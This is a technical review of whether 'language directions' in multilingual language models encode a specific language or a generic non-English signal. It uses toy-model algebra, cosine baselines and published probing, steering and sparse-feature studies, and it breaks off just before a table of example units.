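# Language directions in multilingual models: one specific language or "not English"?

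## What a language direction is and what it might encode

A large language model reads and writes dozens of languages with a single set of weights, so its computation has to represent which language it is processing or producing. Researchers often look for that information in a *language direction*, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) in the model's activation space that they claim represents a language. They use these vectors to detect languages, to switch the language a model writes in, and as evidence about how a model organises what it has learned. A vector is usually named after the text used to compute it, but the name can be wrong. A vector computed from Spanish text may represent Spanish, a group of languages that includes Spanish, or only the fact that the text is not English.

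### One vector from Spanish and English sentences

One way to compute a language direction is to run a thousand Spanish sentences and their English translations through a model, using pairs such as "El tren sale a las nueve" and "The train leaves at nine", then record the model's activations and subtract the English average from the Spanish average. The result is a single vector, v. Most techniques in this field create, refine or use such a vector.

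The activations come from the *residual stream*. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, and point out that what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the vector has 3,584 entries.

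A *direction* is where a vector points, regardless of its length. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a weak and a strong form of a hypothesis that underlies much of this research. The weak form is that concepts in a model correspond to directions in activation space. If this holds for languages, Spanish text should move the residual stream further along a Spanish direction than English text does, and a dot product with that direction measures how far.

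Subtracting one average activation from another gives a *difference of means*. The texts used for the subtracted average are the *contrast set*. Here they are all in English, so v is an *English-contrast direction*. Using translations is meant to cancel out the content, since trains and departure times appear on both sides. This relies on the reasonable assumption that differences between the activations on two mutual translations come mainly from how the model encodes the language. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) calls this an intuitive hypothesis.

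Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, use almost exactly this method for 19 languages. They concatenate six question-and-answer pairs in English and in the target language, average the activations over every token, and take the mean difference over all such samples, always with English as the source. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) instead records activations only at the last position before the model starts its answer. A vector from that position might reflect the language the model is about to write more than the language it has just read.

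A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property of the text. The vector v can serve as a probe if we take its dot product with a new activation and classify the text as Spanish when the result is above some threshold. More often, an algorithm learns the weights from labelled examples. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can work on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

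A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to change what it writes. Adding v gives h′ = h + αv, where h is the residual stream at some layer and α sets the strength. The aim here is to make the model continue an English prompt in Spanish. Probes and steering vectors are interchangeable to some extent. For example, one method in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language steering, trains a linear probe for a language and then uses the probe's weights as the steering vector.

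An *SAE feature* is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that splits an activation into a few active parts. Instead of using the whole of v, researchers can look for the features that change most between the English and the Spanish sentences. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, comparing English with each of Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. They used 1,000 translated pairs per language and dictionaries of 16,384 features. A feature chosen this way separates Spanish from English, but the comparison alone doesn't show that it is specific to Spanish.

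### Why the contrast is usually English

English is the convenient reference language. It and a few other well-resourced languages take up a disproportionate share of pretraining text, as Wang and Koehn (2026) note in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, and models perform best in them. Good examples and parallel corpora are easiest to find with English on one side, and people who want to steer a model's language mostly want to move it out of English. Most people choose English first, though Wang and Koehn use the average over all the other languages as their main reference and keep English for comparison.

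English is a convenient baseline, but it may not be a neutral one. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) reports that switching off the neurons identified with English has a negligible effect on a model's performance in English, while doing the same for other languages clearly harms performance in those languages. English also has far fewer such neurons. The paper's hypothesis is that English works as a pivot and shares its neurons with almost every other language. If English is something like the model's default, then Spanish, Japanese and Swahili may all differ from it partly in the same way, and the Spanish direction v would include that shared difference along with whatever is specific to Spanish.

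### Three readings of the same vector

On the *Spanish reading*, v represents only Spanish. On the *group reading*, it represents a set of languages that includes Spanish, such as the Romance languages or the languages written in Latin script. On the *not-English reading*, it represents the departure from English, and any other foreign language would have given much the same vector. A real v can be a blend of all three, so the practical question is how much each contributes.

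The scores of French, Japanese and Swahili text along v can distinguish the readings. French shares a language family and a script with Spanish, Swahili (a Bantu language) shares only the script, and Japanese shares neither. In the table, "high" means that text in the language scores about as high along v as Spanish text, and "low" means that it scores about as low as English text.

| What v stands for | French text | Japanese text | Swahili text | Output when v is added on an English prompt |
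|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | low, or slightly raised by resemblance | low | low | Spanish |
| Romance languages | high | low | low | a Romance language, probably the one the model knows best |
| Latin script, English excepted | high | low | high | a foreign language in Latin letters |
| Anything not English | high | high | high | whichever foreign language the model already favours |

The script row needs an exception because English uses the Latin alphabet too. Whatever the model computes about Latin letters in general appears in both averages, so the subtraction removes it. Only something narrower, such as accented characters, could remain. A Japanese-minus-English vector, however, could encode "not in Latin letters" instead of "Japanese", and checking it against Russian or Arabic text could rule that out.

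The output column also assumes that adding v has an effect. A direction can track a language well but give poor control over it. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Language Representations Interact* that adding their language directions shifted the odds of individual words but had limited effect on the text the model generated.

None of the readings is far-fetched. The sample outputs of Chou and colleagues support the Spanish reading, because one prompt continues in Chinese, Spanish, Japanese or French depending on the feature they changed. A single generic direction could not produce four different languages, so at least some of what they found is specific to a language.

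Several methods give evidence of group structure. Kirtane and Huang's vectors cluster by family, typology and script. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) finds family groupings among vectors built by contrasting each language with all the others, so the groupings are not an artefact of subtracting English. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 25% of the neurons active on a Japanese task were also active on Chinese ones, and switching off one language's neurons hurt performance in the other. Japanese and Chinese are not related by descent but share many written characters, so this overlap seems to reflect script and vocabulary more than family.

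*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to count the language features that different languages share. In a model trained on 20% English text, non-English languages shared about 89% of these features with one another and about 77% with English. One would expect this pattern under the not-English reading, where "foreign" is a category of its own, but it is not proof. The count does not measure how strongly each feature contributes to v, and the unshared features might be the ones that matter. *Multilingual Steering by Design* also reports a shared multilingual component that persists across families, alongside the groupings.

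Marinov and colleagues come closest to asking this question directly. They studied 28 bilingual contrasts among eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models and found that most directions were nearly perpendicular, and that the remaining overlap tracked linguistic similarity. This leaves the status of v open, although near-perpendicular directions would fit the Spanish reading. The finding holds for pairs of contrasts with no language in common, whereas English-to-Spanish and English-to-French share English. All eight languages also use the Latin alphabet, and the directions come from the models' output vocabulary, not their residual streams.

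### Collapse, and why Spanish hides it

Suppose someone builds a vector from Swahili and English text and adds it to a model's activations, and the model answers in Spanish. This report uses *collapse* to mean that a direction named after one language acts as a generic non-English direction, so the model produces another, better represented language instead. Separate evidence is needed to show that the direction is generic and that the language replacing the intended one is better represented.

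The *generic-direction claim* is that the Swahili vector mostly encodes what all non-English languages have in common, and little that is specific to Swahili. The *fallback claim* is that a model steered away from English without a clear target switches to a particular language, its *fallback language*, and that this is often the non-English language best represented in training.

A generic "not English" direction and collapse into one wrong language can each occur without the other. A generic push might leave the model to follow cues in the prompt, so that a question about Tokyo gets Japanese and one about Nairobi gets Swahili, or it might produce a mixture of languages or no change. A vector might also carry good information about Swahili while the model, having seen too little Swahili to keep a sentence going, switches to Spanish after a few words. The output would look like collapse even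 though the vector was correctly labeled. Wrong-language output is therefore a reason to suspect a generic direction, but it does not establish one. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests for both on the same vectors.

An experiment with Spanish alone can barely distinguish a Spanish vector from a generic "not English" vector if Spanish is the model's most likely non-English output, because both would usually produce Spanish. As a hypothetical example, if a generic vector produces Spanish 90% of the time and a true Spanish vector does so 95% of the time, seeing Spanish multiplies the odds that the vector is specific to Spanish by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If a generic vector produces Swahili 1% of the time and a true Swahili vector does so 50% of the time, a single Swahili answer multiplies the odds that the vector is specific to Swahili by 50, even though the Swahili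 vector succeeds less often than the Spanish one.

Detection can't show which row of the table is correct either. If the researcher tests v on new Spanish and English sentences, it can separate them perfectly under every row, because the test contains no text for which the rows make different predictions. Neither a larger test set in the same two languages nor a better classifier helps.

### What a wrong label costs

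A company might use v to send Spanish conversations to Spanish-speaking reviewers. If v tracks "not English" instead, those reviewers will also receive conversations in Portuguese, Swahili and Japanese, a problem that the Spanish-and-English test could not have revealed. Directions for different language pairs can also overlap. Marinov and colleagues found that their Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separates French from Spanish Wikipedia text, and they warn that such overlap may cause unintended effects across languages when people monitor or intervene on a model.

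When a mislabelled vector is used for steering, speakers of the fallback language still get the language they asked for, but speakers of a less represented language get a different one. Developers have the most reason to want a method that needs no retraining for these less represented languages. An average success rate over a few large languages would hide these failures.

Mislabeling a direction also gives a false account of the model. If a paper reports a Swahili direction that is mostly a not-English direction, readers will conclude that the model represents Swahili separately, which the experiment did not show. Research on truthfulness has run into a similar problem. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) review earlier probes for whether a model treats a statement as true, some of which failed on sentences containing the word "not". They suggest that those probes may have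 found something that merely went along with truth in the training examples, such as close association between words. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in a true sentence about where Beijing is and in the false sentence that denies it. Marks and Tegmark responded by training some of their probes on statements together with their negations, so that association and truth no longer coincided. The equivalent step for a language direction is to include text that is in neither English nor the language the direction is named after.

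## How the comparison text shapes a direction

A difference-of-means direction depends on the comparison text as well as the target text. Subtracting the average for Portuguese text instead of English text from the same Spanish average gives a different vector, yet either vector could be called a "Spanish direction". Simple algebra shows how much of an English-contrast direction can come from English, and how much two such directions must overlap to provide evidence of a generic "not English" signal. Several published angles are close to what the subtraction would produce without such a signal.

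### A toy model of language averages

The toy model used here does not come from a published study. It is deliberately too simple and is meant to supply baselines for real measurements.

Let μ_L be the average activation on text in language L at some layer, with en, es and fr standing for English, Spanish and French. Suppose that

μ_en = c + s_en

μ_L = c + s_L + g, for every language L other than English.

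The constant c is what all text has in common. The specific component s_L is unique to language L, and the generic component g is shared by every language except English. We assume that these parts are perpendicular, that every s_L has the same length s, and that g has length γ. If γ is zero, the model has no "not English" signal. If γ is much larger than s, a vector labeled "Spanish" consists mostly of that signal.

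Some evidence supports treating language as something added to content. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) took activations for the same fact in two languages, such as "capital of Canada" and "hoofdstad van Canada", and assumed that each is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language. They blended the two activations in varying proportions. Accuracy generally stayed between the model's accuracies in the two languages, and only the language of the answer changed. The experiment didn't test whether the language part splits further into g and s_L.

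### Why two English-contrast directions overlap

Subtracting the English average from the Spanish and French averages gives

v_es = g + s_es − s_en

v_fr = g + s_fr − s_en.

The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here the two vectors share g and −s_en, so their dot product is γ² + s². Each has squared length γ² + 2s². Therefore

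cosine = (γ² + s²) / (γ² + 2s²).

With γ = 0 this equals 0.5. It rises to 0.67 when γ = s and to 0.83 when γ = 2s.

Without g, the three averages are equally far from one another, so they form an equilateral triangle. The two English-contrast directions are the sides that meet at the English corner. The angle between them is 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. A generic component moves English away from the other two corners, which narrows the angle and raises the cosine above 0.5.

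A cosine of 0.5 between two language directions shows only that both vectors subtract English. Compared with zero, it looks like overwhelming evidence of a shared "foreign" signal, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. In the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, the cosine of two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.017, roughly a thirtieth of 0.5.

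Sampling noise can produce the same cosine. If a model doesn't represent language at all, the three averages differ only because each comes from a limited sample of text. The error in the English average enters both vectors, so their cosine is again near 0.5 if the samples are independent and equally noisy. Using separate English sentences for each vector removes this source of overlap, though s_en stays in both.

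The formula can also be used to estimate the relative length of g from a measured cosine C. If the formula's assumptions hold, γ²/s² = (2C − 1)/(1 − C), so a cosine of 0.8 would imply that g is about 1.7 times as long as a specific component.

### A threshold that accepts French

For a probe built from v_es, the natural threshold is halfway between the average English score and the average Spanish score. Relative to the English average, the Spanish average is γ² + 2s², so the threshold is γ²/2 + s². The French average is γ² + s², which is γ²/2 above the threshold, so the average French text counts as Spanish whenever γ is greater than zero. The same would be true of average Japanese or Swahili text, because the calculation uses nothing specific to French.

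Individual sentences scatter around their language's average. The table assumes that the scatter along v_es follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3s.

| Length of g | Cosine between v_es and v_fr | Spanish and English sentences labelled correctly | French sentences labelled Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 99.1% | 50% |
| 0.5s | 0.56 | 99.4% | 61% |
| s | 0.67 | 99.8% | 83% |
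| 2s | 0.83 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Accuracy on the usual Spanish-and-English test rises as the probe becomes less specific to Spanish, because a larger generic part, g, puts English further from everything else and makes the test easier. In the toy model, a researcher who used this accuracy to choose among layers or models would tend to pick those with the largest g.

Moving the threshold helps only a little. With γ = s, a threshold halfway between the French and Spanish averages correctly labels about 83% of sentences in each language. A probe built on the difference between Spanish and French would label 99.1% correctly, assuming the same scatter in every direction. The English-contrast probe contains information about Spanish, but much of its length doesn't help distinguish Spanish from French.

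### Changing the contrast set

The simplest peer-contrast direction subtracts French from Spanish:

μ_es − μ_fr = s_es − s_fr.

Both averages contain g, so it cancels, whatever its size. This step doesn't depend on angles or lengths, so it is the most robust result in the model.

Comparing against a single peer language, such as French, recreates the old problem in a new form. The vector now contains −s_fr, so it partly measures the absence of French, and average English text lands exactly on the halfway threshold. Using several peers reduces this effect. If the contrast set is an equal mixture of K other non-English languages, each language's specific component is scaled by 1/K, and English falls on the correct side of the threshold when K is 2 or more.

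The comparison text also changes the baseline for angles between directions. If each non-English language is contrasted with the average of the K others, the baseline cosine between any two of the resulting directions is −1/K, or −0.05 when K is 20. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be a substantial overlap between two such directions, but surprisingly low between two English-contrast directions.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* used a contrast set between these extremes, comparing each of 21 languages with all the others, including English. If the other languages were weighted equally, one-twentieth of g would remain after the subtraction. The paper reports a shared multilingual component among the resulting vectors, but this finding needs careful interpretation. Suitably weighted, vectors of this kind add up to zero, so no direction can overlap positively with all of them. In the toy model,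 the 20 non-English vectors can overlap positively with one another, but only if g is more than about 4.6 times as long as a language-specific component.

The paper measures sharing by the proportion of variance that falls on a single axis, and it picks steering layers where that proportion is about half. In the toy model with γ = 0 it would be about 5%, so the languages in these models are clearly far from independent. But the vectors must fall on both sides of any axis, so the dominant axis might separate groups of languages, perhaps by script or by how well the model knows them, instead of marking something that every language shares.

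### When languages resemble one another

Spanish and French share vocabulary, grammar and an alphabet, so their specific components are unlikely to be perpendicular. Let their dot product be rs², where r is 0 for unrelated languages and 1 for identical ones, and leave everything else unchanged. The cosine between v_es and v_fr becomes

(γ² + (1 + r)s²) / (γ² + 2s²).

With γ = 0 and r = 1/3 this is 0.67, the same value that γ = s gives for unrelated languages. A single cosine between Spanish and French therefore can't show whether the overlap comes from a generic component or from the languages being related. The probe has the same weakness, because average French text now exceeds the halfway threshold by γ²/2 + rs² and can count as Spanish just because the languages are related. Distant languages are more informative. If v_es overlaps as much with the Japanese and Swahili directions as with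 the French one, Romance vocabulary can't be the explanation.

Peer contrasts remove whatever the peers share with the target, even if the researcher wanted to keep it. Subtracting Portuguese from Spanish discards most of what makes both of them Romance languages. If r were 0.8, the vector would be less than half as long as one made with an unrelated peer. It might separate the two languages well but be too weak for steering. A contrast set of Japanese, Swahili and Finnish would keep the Romance part, so the vector could still respond to French.

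The generic component g cancels exactly only if it is equally strong on both sides of the subtraction, but its strength might also vary between languages. For example, if the model represents Swahili as "more foreign" than German, the Swahili average might contain 1.5g while the average over its peers contains g. The Swahili peer-contrast direction would then still contain 0.5g.

The baseline of 0.5 also assumes that the English component is as long as the others, which it may not be. If its length is e, the cosine for two unrelated languages is (γ² + e²)/(γ² + e² + s²). With no English or generic component (e = γ = 0), the two vectors would be perpendicular. Earlier evidence suggests that English has far fewer dedicated neurons than other languages, so e might be small, but the number of neurons doesn't measure length in activation space.

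### What counts as perpendicular

All these cosines depend on how we measure angles inside a model, a choice that usually goes unstated. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) showed in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training doesn't determine how to measure angles at the last step of a language model.

In that step the model has a final activation h and a stored output vector u(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. It takes the dot product of h with each u(y), and tokens with larger dot products are more probable. The predictions depend only on these dot products. For example, the output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we multiply the first entry of every output vector by 3 and divide the first entry of every h by 3, all the dot products and predictions stay the same. But the two vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have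 a cosine of 0.8. More generally, a matching change to h can offset any invertible linear change to the output vectors.

Choosing a way to measure angles therefore requires a further principle. Park and colleagues propose that directions for *causally separable* concepts should be perpendicular, and they call a measure with this property a *causal inner product*. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

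To estimate one, they assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French instead of English says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This connects separability to correlations across the vocabulary, which anyone with the model's weights can compute. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the covariance matrix Cov(u) of the output vectors, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary.
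2. Multiply output vectors, or differences between them, by Cov(u)^(−1/2). This operation, called *whitening*, rescales the space until the cloud of vocabulary vectors has equal spread in every direction and no correlations.
3. Take ordinary dot products in the rescaled space. For two differences a and b, the result is aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b.

The derivation leaves one free parameter for each dimension of the space. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principled reason for this choice.

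They also give English-to-French and English-to-Russian as an example of concepts that are not causally separable, because a word can't change to both French and Russian at once. The framework therefore doesn't predict that those two directions are perpendicular, and an overlap between them wouldn't contradict it.

Park and colleagues ran their experiments on LLaMA-2-7B, whose training data was about 90% English, and included four language contrasts: English-to-French, French-to-German, French-to-Spanish and German-to-Spanish. They built each contrast from 22 to 46 word pairs, such as "April" and "avril". In a heat map of overlaps among 27 concepts, the language contrasts form a block, which they attribute to semantic similarity. Another possible explanation, based on the toy model, is that the contrasts share languages. Five of the six possible pairs of contrasts have a language in common,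 which is enough to create overlap.

The same heat map shows what looks very much like cancellation. The direction from lower-case to upper-case words overlapped with three of the language contrasts but not with French-to-Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while English and German each have their own. If so, capitalization rules contributed to a language direction only when the two languages differed on them. A "not English" signal is much more complex than a spelling convention, but it would cancel out in the same way when both languages shared it.

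In the toy model, the choice of inner product can change the ratio γ/s and any cosine computed from it, because whitening changes lengths and angles. But g cancels in a peer contrast under any inner product, since the cancellation involves only subtraction.

### Twenty-eight contrasts among eight languages

Marinov and colleagues applied this method to eight languages (English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 language pairs, they collected translated words, averaged the differences between the words' output vectors, and normalized the result with the causal inner product.

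The researchers first checked that each average represents a consistent direction. For every word pair, they recomputed the direction without that pair and measured how far the pair's difference pointed along it. For most language pairs, translations lined up much better than random word pairs did. The result was clear for English–French and German–English, and weaker but still better than chance for Dutch–Swedish.

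They then computed the overlap between every pair of directions. As described above, most contrasts were nearly perpendicular, with exceptions that tracked linguistic similarity. That result covers pairs of contrasts with no language in common, and we can learn very little about g from it because two such contrasts can't both include English. In the toy model, English-to-Spanish is g + s_es − s_en and German-to-Italian is s_it − s_de, so their dot product is zero whatever the size of g.

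The 28 contrasts form 378 pairs. Of these, 210 share no language and 168 share exactly one, which is English in 21 pairs. If both contrasts in a pair point away from the shared language, the toy model predicts a cosine of 0.5 when all three languages are non-English. It predicts more than 0.5 when the shared language is English and γ is greater than zero. Comparing the 21 pairs that share English with the corresponding pairs that share French or German would therefore directly test for a generic component in the output vocabulary. The paper plots its overlaps as shades in a heat map and gives no averages by shared language.

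Even the reported near-perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it seems. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening in a high-dimensional space makes most concept directions nearly perpendicular by default. It repeats a closely related analysis on material that shouldn't show the pattern. Words for joy came out almost perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random, unrelated objects gave similar results, as did output vectors from an untrained model. The typical cosine between random vectors in n dimensions is about 1/√n, or 0.022 in the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions.

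Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that near-perpendicular directions can arise this way and put more weight on the exceptions. This is reasonable, because random geometry gives no reason for overlaps to be larger between related languages. But some of the exceptions may come from spelling rather than anything deeper. Marinov and colleagues found that contrasts involving German overlap with the capitalization direction, which fits the German rule of capitalizing every noun.

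They also looked for structure within language families, following *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extended the framework to categories without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. The four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron, which is a four-cornered *simplex*, a shape in which every corner is joined to every other. The tetrahedron is roughly perpendicular to a direction for the Germanic family as a whole, and more similar languages sit closer together. The Romance languages form the same kind of shape.

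In the toy model, too, the non-English languages form a simplex, and g is perpendicular to all the differences among them, just as the family direction is perpendicular to the differences among Germanic languages. A family direction is therefore like the generic component, but for a smaller group of languages. In the Germanic analysis, however, English is one of the simplex's four corners. Marinov and colleagues modelled only Germanic and Romance as higher-level categories, so a category made up of the seven non-English languages remains untested. The random controls in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* are relevant here too, because arbitrary categories also formed simplices.

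Marinov and colleagues also measured the model's activations along each direction on Wikipedia passages. French and Spanish passages separated clearly along directions that involve French or Spanish, but overlapped heavily along German-to-English. The toy model predicts this overlap with or without g, because French and Spanish contain equal amounts of g. Steering gave little control over the generated text, but the odds of target words moved steadily in the expected direction as the strength increased, by amounts that varied between language pairs.

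The word lists limit how far these results generalize. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens in the model's vocabulary, which excludes many ordinary words, particularly longer ones. Some of the remaining words are also fragments of English words, such as French "est", which appears in "estuary". The Dutch, Swedish, Portuguese and Italian words came from Google Translate. All eight languages are Indo-European, so the study lacks unrelated languages such as Japanese or Swahili, which would be the most useful for telling kinship from a generic signal. A direction averaged from output vectors may also differ from one averaged over sentences in a middle layer, which is the kind most people use for steering.

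### Reading published cosines against the baseline

Schut and colleagues define a language vector as the average for the target language minus the average for English, so the 0.5 baseline would apply to the cosine between two of these vectors. They don't report that cosine, and the cosines of about 0.8 that they do report are for a different kind of vector.

The 0.8 refers to *topic vectors*, such as the difference between sentences about love and sentences about hate. Schut and colleagues computed these separately in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, then compared them across languages in four large models. (The quantity is labelled a distance in the plot captions but a similarity in the text.) When both sides of a contrast are in the same language, c, g and s_L all cancel. If content and language simply added up, the Dutch and French versions would be identical apart from noise,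 with a cosine of 1. A value of 0.8 therefore suggests that adding content and language is a good but imperfect approximation. The formula for English-contrast directions doesn't apply here, so the γ ≈ 1.7s it would give for 0.8 is meaningless.

Schut and colleagues also found that adding the appropriate language vector made the topic vectors more similar, so the subtraction must have left some language information in them. Likewise, language directions probably contain some information about the topics of the text used to compute them.

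Other results in the same paper suggest where a generic component might come from. Schut and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to show which word that layer is closest to producing. While the models were writing Mandarin, an English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model with the broadest language training of the four. If a model often forms "water" before converting it to "eau" or "Wasser", all non-English output needs a conversion step that English output doesn't. A signal that triggers the conversion would behave like g. This mechanism is speculative, since the experiment wasn't designed to isolate such a signal.

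*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) reports cosines typically above 0.45 between mean-difference vectors for instructions about language, with Bengali and Hindi above 0.6. The paper interprets these values as a sign of shared latent structure among language steering signals. However, if all the vectors are differences from a common baseline, we would expect cosines of about 0.5 even between unrelated languages with no generic component. The value for Bengali and Hindi stands out from the other pairs, which the resemblance between the two languages could explain. Most of the SAE features selected for comparison had cosines near zero. Those features aren't differences from a common baseline, so this result fits the idea that the subtraction creates much of the overlap, although the way sparse autoencoders are trained could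 also contribute to the low cosines.

Kirtane and Huang always subtract English, so their vectors need the same adjustment. An overall similarity near 0.5 would be unremarkable for them. But a baseline common to all pairs wouldn't make related languages cluster, since clustering is a difference between pairs.

Noise makes measured cosines harder to compare, especially for languages with little training data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) shows how to check for it, using a direction for a model's default assistant character computed in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The Swahili direction had a cosine of only 0.378 with the English one. To see whether noise could explain this, the researchers computed each direction twice from independent runs. The two English versions agreed at 0.969 and the two Swahili versions at 0.886. If the errors are independent,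 even identical underlying directions would show a cosine of only about √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.93, so noise explains at most a small part of the gap. Language directions need the same check, but sharing an English sample can raise their cosines as well as lower them.

The layer matters too. *CLaS-Bench* applied four methods to Aya-Expanse-8B and found with each that language-specific information is concentrated in later layers. In the toy model, s may grow with depth, and γ need not grow with it. The benchmark also reports cosines among 32 languages averaged over all layers. That average could combine early layers where the vectors are almost parallel with late layers where they are well separated. An angle is much easier to interpret when measured at the layer where someone intends to use the vector.

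### What angles leave undecided

If two English-contrast directions for distant languages had a cosine of 0.55 after correcting for noise, they couldn't both consist almost entirely of a shared component, though one of them still might. A cosine of 0.95 would mean that the two directions are nearly interchangeable. Values in between are harder to interpret because γ, e and family resemblance can all produce them.

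Even with more data, we couldn't determine from language averages alone whether all other languages share a foreign signal or English has an unusually strong signal of its own. Suppose we fold the generic component g into the constant, so that c′ = c + g. Every non-English average is then c′ + s_L, and the English average is c′ + (s_en − g). The averages themselves haven't changed, so no angle or distance between them can distinguish the two descriptions. The difference hardly matters for someone adding v_es to a model, since the vector is the same either way. It matters a great deal for a claim that the model has a category for foreign languages, which would need evidence from individual features or from interventions.

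The angle between two language vectors also does not determine what a steered model will write. With γ = 2s, the Spanish and French vectors are only about 34 degrees apart, but v_es still contains all of s_es. Later layers might respond strongly to that part and produce good Spanish. But rescaling every steering vector to the same length would weaken the language-specific part. In a vector of length 1, s_es has length 0.71 when γ = 0 but only 0.41 when γ = 2s, so at the same steering strength, the Spanish and French vectors would add less of what distinguishes them.

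The risk would be greater for a language that the model knows poorly, if weaker knowledge of a language means a shorter specific component. If γ = s and the Swahili component is a third as long as the Spanish one, the part that all English-contrast directions share accounts for two-thirds of the squared length of the Spanish vector and 95% of that of the Swahili vector. Cosines alone can't show whether poorly represented languages have shorter specific components, or which language the model would write if the shared part dominated.

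## Probes, neurons and features that respond to one language

If a probe, neuron or SAE feature responds to Spanish text, the model's activations must contain some signal correlated with Spanish. But the model may not use that signal, and French, Japanese or Swahili text may produce the same one. Studies that score many languages at once can check whether other languages share the signal, but their results depend heavily on which languages they include and how they count responses.

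### Probes trained on two languages

Very little data is enough to tell two languages apart inside a model. In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) ran 50 parallel sentences through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They computed the *first principal component* of the final-layer activations, which is the axis along which the activations vary most. Because the sentences are translations of each other, this axis should nearly coincide with the difference between the two languages' mean activations. They then used a simple classifier to identify the language of new sentences from only their position along this axis.

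On 100 further parallel samples, the classifier was right 99% of the time for English and Russian, 98% for both English and Chinese and English and Hindi, and 95% for English and Spanish. Goncharov and colleagues attribute the lower Spanish figure to the closer relationship between Spanish and English, but with so few samples the gap amounts to only a few errors.

All four pairs include English, so these are English-contrast directions, and the threshold calculation in the previous section applies to them. High accuracy on a pair therefore doesn't show where a third language falls along the direction. French sentences could fall anywhere along the English–Spanish axis without changing the 95% accuracy. The classifier has only two possible outputs, so it must label a French sentence English or Spanish, and it may do so with high confidence.

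The Hindi result shows that detecting a language accurately does not guarantee control over it. Goncharov and colleagues took 1,000 English passages from TED talks, translated the second half of each into another language, and tried to restore the model's all-English predictions by adjusting its activations along the language axis. They measured success by KL divergence, which is lower when two sets of predictions are more alike. It fell from 8.94 to 5.19 for Chinese but stayed at 8.73 for Hindi, where the best steering strength they found was zero, although the probe identified both languages equally accurately. They suggest that tokenization or a shortage of Hindi training data might be responsible.

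Probes trained on more languages are less likely to mislead, but they also don't settle whether a language direction represents one specific language or "not English". *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) tested five languages in six models, found that small neural networks beat linear probes by less than one percentage point on average, and concluded that language is encoded as a global direction. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear boundary can almost always separate one of five compact clusters from the other four. In the toy model, this works for any s greater than zero, however large the generic component g is, because the probe doesn't have to use g.

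A more direct test would be to train a probe on English and one foreign language, then run it on languages it wasn't trained on. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test for grammaticality. Probes trained on English sentences transferred to some extent to Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, while probes trained on other languages transferred less well. There doesn't appear to be a published equivalent for language identity. A grammaticality probe that works on new languages has found something general, but a "Spanish" probe that also responds to Japanese isn't specific to Spanish and may be detecting "not English".

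### Scoring a unit on several languages

Instead of training a probe, researchers can examine the units a model already has. A unit here is either an SAE feature or a *neuron*, one of the numbers that a feed-forward layer computes between its input and its output. The most common measure is *language activation probability entropy*, or LAPE, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. It takes three steps:

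1. For each language, find the proportion of tokens on which the unit fires, meaning that its activation is above zero.
2. Divide these proportions by their total so that they sum to one.
3. Compute the entropy of the result, −Σ p ln p, where p is each language's share.

Entropy is zero if a unit fires in only one language, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, if the unit fires equally often in all K languages. A low score therefore indicates that a unit is language-specific.

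The table applies this to three invented units. One responds only to Spanish, one to anything that isn't English, and one to all text. Each fires on 60% of tokens in the languages it responds to, and the first two fire on 1% of tokens in other languages.

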